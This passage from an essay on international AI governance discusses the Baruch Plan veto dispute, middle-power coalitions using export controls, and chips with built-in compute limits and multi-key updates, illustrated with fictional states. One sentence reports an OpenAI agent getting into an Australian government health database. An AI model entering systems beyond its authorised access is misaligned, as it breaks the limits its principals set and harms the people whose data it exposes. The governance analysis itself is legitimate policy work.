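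Dean Acheson, who had overseen the original proposal at the State Department, thought Baruch's veto clause pointless, because if a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war under any voting rule. He may have been right. Stalin was also so determined to build a bomb that he would probably have refused any version of the plan, so the voting rule was at most one cause of the failure.

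Still, the dispute shows how much a state's view of voting rules can depend on whether it expects to win. In 1945 the United States insisted on a veto over the use of force. A year later it wanted no veto over punishment for atomic violations, confident that most members would side with it. On AI the positions have partly reversed. The United States, which lost the UN vote on AI in November 2026, rejects global control, while China is more comfortable with a body where it has many supporters. AI also differs from the atomic case because two states already have leading developers, so neither can offer to give up a monopoly in return for the other's consent.

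### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers, states with real influence but much less than the United States or China, have their own reasons to want a say. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Security Council meeting that an AI agent made by OpenAI had got into a government database of health statistics. If a treaty had covered the incident, Australia would have been accusing a company from the state most able to enforce the rules.

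Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, says in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and their host governments. Middle powers could enforce some rules too. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could jointly withhold machines, chemicals and memory from a country that broke an agreed rule. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could bar companies from selling models that had not passed a common safety test. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together instead of bargaining separately with great powers. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

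The members of such a coalition would decide disputes together, perhaps by majority, since none would be strong enough to dominate the others. States able to enforce the rules would still be judging outsiders, so the objection that power does not give a state the right to decide would still apply. But a member would find it harder to use the coalition against a rival, because the other members would be similarly strong and have different industries and allies.

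Their power has practical limits. Refusing to sell new machines would slow the growth of computing in the United States, but American companies would keep the chips they already have. A market ban would do little to stop a government from training a model for its own army. The United States also supplies essential parts for ASML's machines and keeps troops in Japan and South Korea, so it could do these countries serious harm if they resisted. They would also lose large sales. A coalition could set conditions for selling AI to its own citizens more easily than it could forbid a great power to build it.

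### Rules built into chips

Another way to reduce dependence on great powers is to have AI chips apply agreed rules themselves. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe how this might work between states that distrust each other. Their paper is *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned. Each chip would contain a second, secure processor that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking a rule. A sealed enclosure would protect the processor, and the device would disable itself if it detected tampering.

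Governments would have to trust the design before they relied on it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could examine an existing design or develop a new one together. Two hostile blocs could instead each supply a processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the security cost from, say, 5% to 10% of a chip's price. An international body would then watch the factories, track the chips and take apart a small random sample. If it tested one device in 1,000, it would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

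In Belmark, chips of this kind could have recorded how many operations each run used and whether the second run began with the first model. Those records would have settled the facts without Ardenia's estimates. Chips programmed to keep linked runs within a combined 10²⁸ operations would have stopped the second run at the limit, and nobody would have had to vote on a chip ban. But someone would have had to decide in advance that linked runs count as one. Whoever wrote and updated the chips' instructions would have much of the power to interpret the rule and decide whether it had been broken.

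Aarne and Petrie consider updates that need the agreement of several approvers, or a supermajority, with a basic set of rules to fall back on. Suppose Corvia, Delmont, Estria and two states elected by the other members each hold a key, and the chips accept an update signed with any four. Neither Corvia nor Delmont could change the rules or block a change alone, though together they could block one. If all five had to sign, each would have a veto. If updates also expired, a state that preferred the basic rules would have more power, because it could bring them back by refusing to sign a renewal.

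The chip makers would have to consent to this arrangement when they adopted it, but not every time a rule applied. That is its main advantage over a council whose members must agree to each punishment, but it also makes mistakes and deadlocks more serious. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, so a limit that made sense one year might be too loose the next. If the approvers could not agree on a new limit, every chip would keep applying the old one. Anyone who stole or captured enough keys might control much of the world's AI computing.

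Suspicion of foreign chips would be hard to overcome. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip contained any hidden way to control it. A design with processors from two blocs might reassure both sides, but either side could presumably sabotage the chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

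Even with these chips, states would still have to enforce the rules. Companies already own millions of chips without such controls, and a state with its own factories could make more in secret. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the old chips and expect intelligence agencies to search for violations. They assume that the threat of retaliation would deter attacks that others could detect. If inspectors found that Corvia had made unregistered chips, the other members would still have to agree on the finding and persuade someone to punish Corvia.
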